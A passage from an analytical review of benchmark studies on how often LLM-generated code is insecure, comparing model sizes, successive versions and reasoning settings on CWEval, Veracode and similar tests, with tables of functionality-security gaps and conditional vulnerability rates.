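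The types of task each model solves could also make the trend steeper. For the vaguest prompts, the average vulnerability rate was about 4% on tasks about calculation errors, 50% on access control and 59% on handling exceptional conditions. Vague prompts also led to fewer working programs. If the small models' working programs were mostly for calculation tasks, that alone would make the large models look less secure. The published size comparison doesn't adjust for this.

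### Veracode's tests

Veracode sells tools for finding security weaknesses, so it has a commercial interest in how insecure generated code appears, but its tests are worth considering because they cover more than 100 models, with 80 tasks in four languages. In its October 2025 update, Veracode (2025) found significant improvement only in OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models, while most other providers' results stagnated. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reported that models still often failed on cross-site scripting and log injection.

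These results are about newer versions more than larger ones. A flat average could also hide progress on some weaknesses if others hardly change. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* makes the similar point that a Python team and a Java team may get quite different security from the same new model.

### Eight sizes, three different trends

Patir and colleagues provide a better test of size, with four models each from the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families. Their 307 tasks describe a program in plain language, without starting code. Each task has about six functional and six security tests. A program counts as working only if it passes all the functional tests, and as secure only if it passes all the security tests. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published Python results.

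| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Gap | Insecure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 8.4% | 0.4% | 8.0 points | 95% |
| Qwen3 4B | 18.3% | 3.3% | 15.0 points | 82% |
| Qwen3 14B | 27.4% | 5.6% | 21.8 points | 80% |
| Qwen3 32B | 31.1% | 8.3% | 22.8 points | 73% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 7.6% | 1.1% | 6.5 points | 86% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 15.7% | 4.7% | 11.0 points | 70% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 27.6% | 6.6% | 21.0 points | 76% |
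| Gemma-3 27B | 27.3% | 6.9% | 20.4 points | 75% |

As Qwen3 models get larger, the joint rate and the conditional vulnerability rate improve, but the functionality-security gap gets worse. All three results are correct. They can point in different directions because the joint rate and the gap also depend on how much of a model's code works.

Patir and colleagues emphasize that functional correctness rises faster than joint correctness. This is true in percentage points, since the share of working programs rises by 22.7 points and the joint rate by 7.9. But the joint rate rises faster in relative terms, becoming about twenty times as large while the share of working programs becomes almost four times as large.

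The evidence for a lower conditional rate is weaker than it may appear from the table. The smallest Qwen3 model's joint rate of 0.4% comes from one program out of about 20 that worked. Qwen3's conditional rate falls by only nine points from 4B to 32B, and Gemma-3's rises from 4B to 27B. Larger models also solve a different mix of tasks.

The judging rule could also exaggerate the improvement with size. Under the paper's threat model, a program passes a security test if the attack fails. But the judge, GPT-5 nano, is instructed to fail a program without a security control even if the attack fails for another reason. This stricter rule would lower small models' scores more if they more often write simple programs that happen to resist an attack. Hand labels show that the judge is fairly accurate overall, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy by model size.

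### Successive versions on CWEval

Cannavale and colleagues tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. Each model wrote ten programs for each of CWEval's 119 tasks, and the main results use k = 10. For the latest versions, the gap was 10 points for GPT, 17.7 for Claude Sonnet and 25.2 for Llama.

The title *Smarter, but Not Safer* is more negative than the paper's results. The paper puts the improvement in the proprietary models at about 5 points, but this matches only the early updates. Between the first and last versions, the gap narrowed by 21.6 points for GPT, about two-thirds of its original size, and by 12.9 points for Claude Sonnet. Llama showed no significant change.

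The paper also concludes that scaling does not automatically improve security. Its design can't test this, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their models' sizes, and the first three Llama versions all have 70 billion parameters. The Llama result shows only that newer training did not narrow the gap at a constant size.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* extended the comparison to 32 models from seven families, with 100 programs per model for each task and 380,800 in all. It divides each family's history into three versions and estimates the change in the gap with a regression that accounts for the models attempting the same tasks. The table gives the change from the first flagship to the newest, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

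| Family | First and newest flagship | Parameters | Reasons before answering | Gap at k = 1 | Gap at k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | Undisclosed | Only the newest | −17.5* | −14.8* |
| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | 671B, 1.6T | Neither | −9.4* | −16.0* |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | 230B, 428B | Both | −5.6* | −8.5* |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | 235B, 397B | Both | −5.0* | −3.3 |
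| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | 355B, 744B | Both | −4.6* | −7.7* |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | 1T, 1T | Both | −3.7* | Not significant |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | Only the newest | −2.7 | −10.7* |

In every family, the newest flagship writes more code that is both functional and secure than the first flagship did. The gap also narrows significantly in every family for at least one value of k. At k = 1, a narrower gap means a lower conditional rate unless the share of working programs has fallen. For OpenAI, that share rose while the gap shrank from about 30 points to 13, so the conditional rate must have more than halved.

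Progress was uneven. At k = 50, the middle versions from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot had significantly wider gaps than each developer's first version. OpenAI's gap narrowed between GPT-4o and GPT-5 but did not narrow further with GPT-5.6 Sol.

An improving average can also hide new problems. GPT-4o never read past the end of a buffer in the out-of-bounds tasks, but OpenAI's newest models sometimes do. Cannavale and colleagues found the same kind of regression in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and attribute it to more complicated pointer arithmetic. Both studies used the same few tasks, so the second is not independent evidence of a general problem with memory safety.

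### Why Google's gap barely moved

Google's flagships are the case from section 7 in which the conditional rate fell while the gap stayed near 30 points. The newest gap is 28 points, and since it narrowed by 2.7 points, the first must have been about 31. Out of 100 programs from each model:

```
Gemini 1.5 Pro: 69 work, 31 of these are insecure    31 / 69 = 45%
Gemini 3.1 Pro: 94 work, 28 of these are insecure    28 / 94 = 30%
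```

The paper does not report the conditional rates, which are calculated here from its rounded figures. The number of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 38 to 66 between the two models.

Part of the fall in the conditional rate could still come from a change in which tasks the model solves. Suppose that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeds wherever Gemini 1.5 Pro did and writes 25 more working programs. If all 25 were secure, 28 of the other 69 would be insecure, or 41%, so the rate on the work both models can do would have fallen by only about four points. If the 25 were insecure as often as the rest, the rate on that shared work would have fallen to 30%. Conditional rates for each task would show which case is closer to the truth.

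### Flagship and compact models

The most direct evidence about size on CWEval comes from *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, which compares 11 pairs of flagship and compact models, each at k = 1 and k = 50. The table shows the compact model's gap minus the flagship's, in percentage points, so a positive number means the compact model has the wider gap. An asterisk again marks significance.

| Flagship and compact model | Parameters | k = 1 | k = 50 |
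|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash | Undisclosed | +4.5 | +8.4* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Undisclosed | +8.2* | +6.8* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash | Undisclosed | −4.8* | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Undisclosed | +0.4 | +5.3* |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | Undisclosed | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | Undisclosed | +6.3* | +4.0* |
| Qwen 3 | 235B and 30B | +1.0 | +9.8* |
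| Qwen 3 Coder | 480B and 30B | −2.9 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 397B and 27B | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash | 1.6T and 284B | +5.9* | +4.2 |
| GLM 4.7 and 4.7 Flash | 355B and 30B | +1.9 | −1.5 |

Of the 22 comparisons, 13 show no significant difference. In eight of the other nine, the compact model has the wider gap. If size had no effect, we would expect about one significant result by chance, and it would be equally likely to favor either model. Some disadvantage for compact models therefore seems real, although the comparisons at the two values of k use the same programs and so are not independent.

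The results for the Gemini 1.5 pair and for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini come from the original *CWEval* data. In both pairs, the smaller model is significantly worse only at k = 50. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly differ at k = 1, but with 50 attempts, GPT-4o finds a secure solution to more of the tasks it can solve.

Model sizes are public for only five of the pairs. In these, the flagship has roughly six to sixteen times as many parameters as the compact model, but only two of the ten comparisons are significant. A large difference in size evidently doesn't guarantee a large difference in the gap.

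However, two models with equal gaps can differ in how often their working code is insecure. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* describes GLM 4.7 Flash as weaker overall than GLM 4.7 but not less secure in particular, because its joint rate and its share of working programs are lower by a similar amount. But if GLM 4.7 wrote 90 working programs and GLM 4.7 Flash wrote 70, and 25 from each were insecure, the gaps would be equal, while the share of working programs that were insecure would be 28% for GLM 4.7 and 36% for GLM 4.7 Flash. By that conditional rate, GLM 4.7 Flash is less secure, and the same problem may affect other pairs that show no significant difference.

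The opposite exception, Gemini 3.7 Flash, is also less striking than it first appears. It has about the same joint rate as the flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its narrower gap must mean that fewer of its programs work, about 89% compared with 94%. Its conditional rate is then about 26%, compared with 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is still slightly better, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was released six months later.

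The clearest disadvantage for a smaller model is in DeepSeek V4, whose two models came out on the same day and don't reason before answering. At k = 1, the compact model's gap is 5.9 points wider than the flagship's. A difference in ability can't explain much of this, because the compact model writes working code almost as often.

### Separating size from training and reasoning

Newer models are often larger. DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax each released a second version the same size as the first, then a much larger third. At k = 1, none of the three narrowed its gap significantly until the third version. Size could explain this, but so could the third versions' newer training. Kimi K2.7 Code narrowed its gap without an increase in size, and at k = 50 DeepSeek's second version improved by 11.4 points at the same size.

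Comparing a new compact model with an old flagship separates the two influences better, because size and release date then point in opposite directions. Adding the differences in the two tables above gives these results at k = 1:

- DeepSeek V4 Flash has less than half as many parameters as DeepSeek V3, but its gap is about 3.5 points narrower (−9.4 + 5.9).
- The 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 has about a ninth as many parameters as the first Qwen 3 flagship, but its gap is about 5.4 points narrower (−5.0 − 0.4).

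The study did not test these differences for significance, and a gap can narrow because less code works. Still, the differences suggest that changes in training over a year or so can matter more than a large difference in model size. The studies can't show which changes were responsible, because developers rarely disclose enough about their training data and methods.

Training that improves programming ability does not necessarily improve security. In Patir and colleagues' results, Llama 2 7B wrote working programs for 8.3% of tasks, and CodeLlama 7B, which Meta built by training Llama 2 further on code, did so for 15.3%. The joint rate also nearly doubled, from 1.3% to 2.4%, but the conditional rate was 84% for both models, so the training produced more working code without making that code more secure.

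Reasoning before answering may also explain newer models' progress, since GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro don't reason and their successors do. But reasoning isn't necessary for progress, because DeepSeek's gap narrowed across three versions that all answered without it. When Cannavale and colleagues switched reasoning off for GPT-5.2, its gap at k = 1 was 14.4 points, close to the 13 points of GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning.

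Patir and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning more directly by running the same models with more and less reasoning. The conditional rates below are again calculated from their Python results.

| Model | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 73% | 76% |
| Nemotron Super 49B | 78% | 74% |

GPT-5 improved noticeably, but the other three models changed by only a few points in different directions. With one program per task, changes this small could easily be chance. Extra reasoning may help some models, but it doesn't reliably make working code more secure.

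### Trends that hold under different tests

Whether larger models appear to write less secure code depends heavily on the test. CyberSecEval found this pattern with tasks chosen because their original code was insecure, and Wang, Zhong and colleagues found it by comparing models from different families. The pattern doesn't appear in the size comparisons that run the code, where the larger model's working programs are usually about as secure as the smaller one's, or somewhat more secure. In both Qwen3 and Gemma-3, however, the largest model writes many more programs that work but are insecure than the smallest does, because more of its programs work.

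The evidence for improvement across versions is stronger, at least for recent models. Two studies found that OpenAI's models improved on CWEval, and Yu and colleagues' BaxBench results show a similar improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. The evidence for other developers' models is less consistent. Veracode found mostly stagnation, while *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* found modest gains.

Among older models, Yan and colleagues found that CodeQL flagged 15.0% of GPT-4o's programs on SecCodePLT and only 7.7% of GPT-3.5's. This rate covers all programs, whether or not they work, and GPT-4o is much better at writing code that works, so the increase may not mean that its working code is less secure.

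Changing the benchmark affects absolute rates far more than some rankings. Patir and colleagues list joint rates for GPT-5 nano of 10.2% on their own tasks, 35.0% on BaxBench and 58.8% on CWEval. On all three, it still ranks above Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranks above Llama 3.1 8B. Three models are too few to show that rankings generally agree, and because joint rates depend on ability, this agreement may be weak evidence about security.

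Trends also differ between languages. The size results from CodeLlama, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 cover only Python. On CWEval, for 27 of the 32 models, working programs were insecure most often in C among the main languages. From the first to the newest versions, C improved the least of these languages in four model families but the most in OpenAI's. A size trend measured in Python may therefore not apply to C.

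On CWEval, nearly all working programs for the log injection tasks are insecure, whether the model is old or new, flagship or compact. The same is true of HTTP response splitting, in which an attacker uses line breaks to add headers or content to a web server's reply, for all but OpenAI's models. GPT-5 wrote more than half of its working programs for those tasks securely. Preventing the attack only requires removing line breaks from the input, so the other models probably don't lack the programming ability to do it. Analyzer errors and broken code can't explain the high insecure-code rates for these two weaknesses, because the rates come from attack tests on working programs, but each rate is based on only a handful of tasks.
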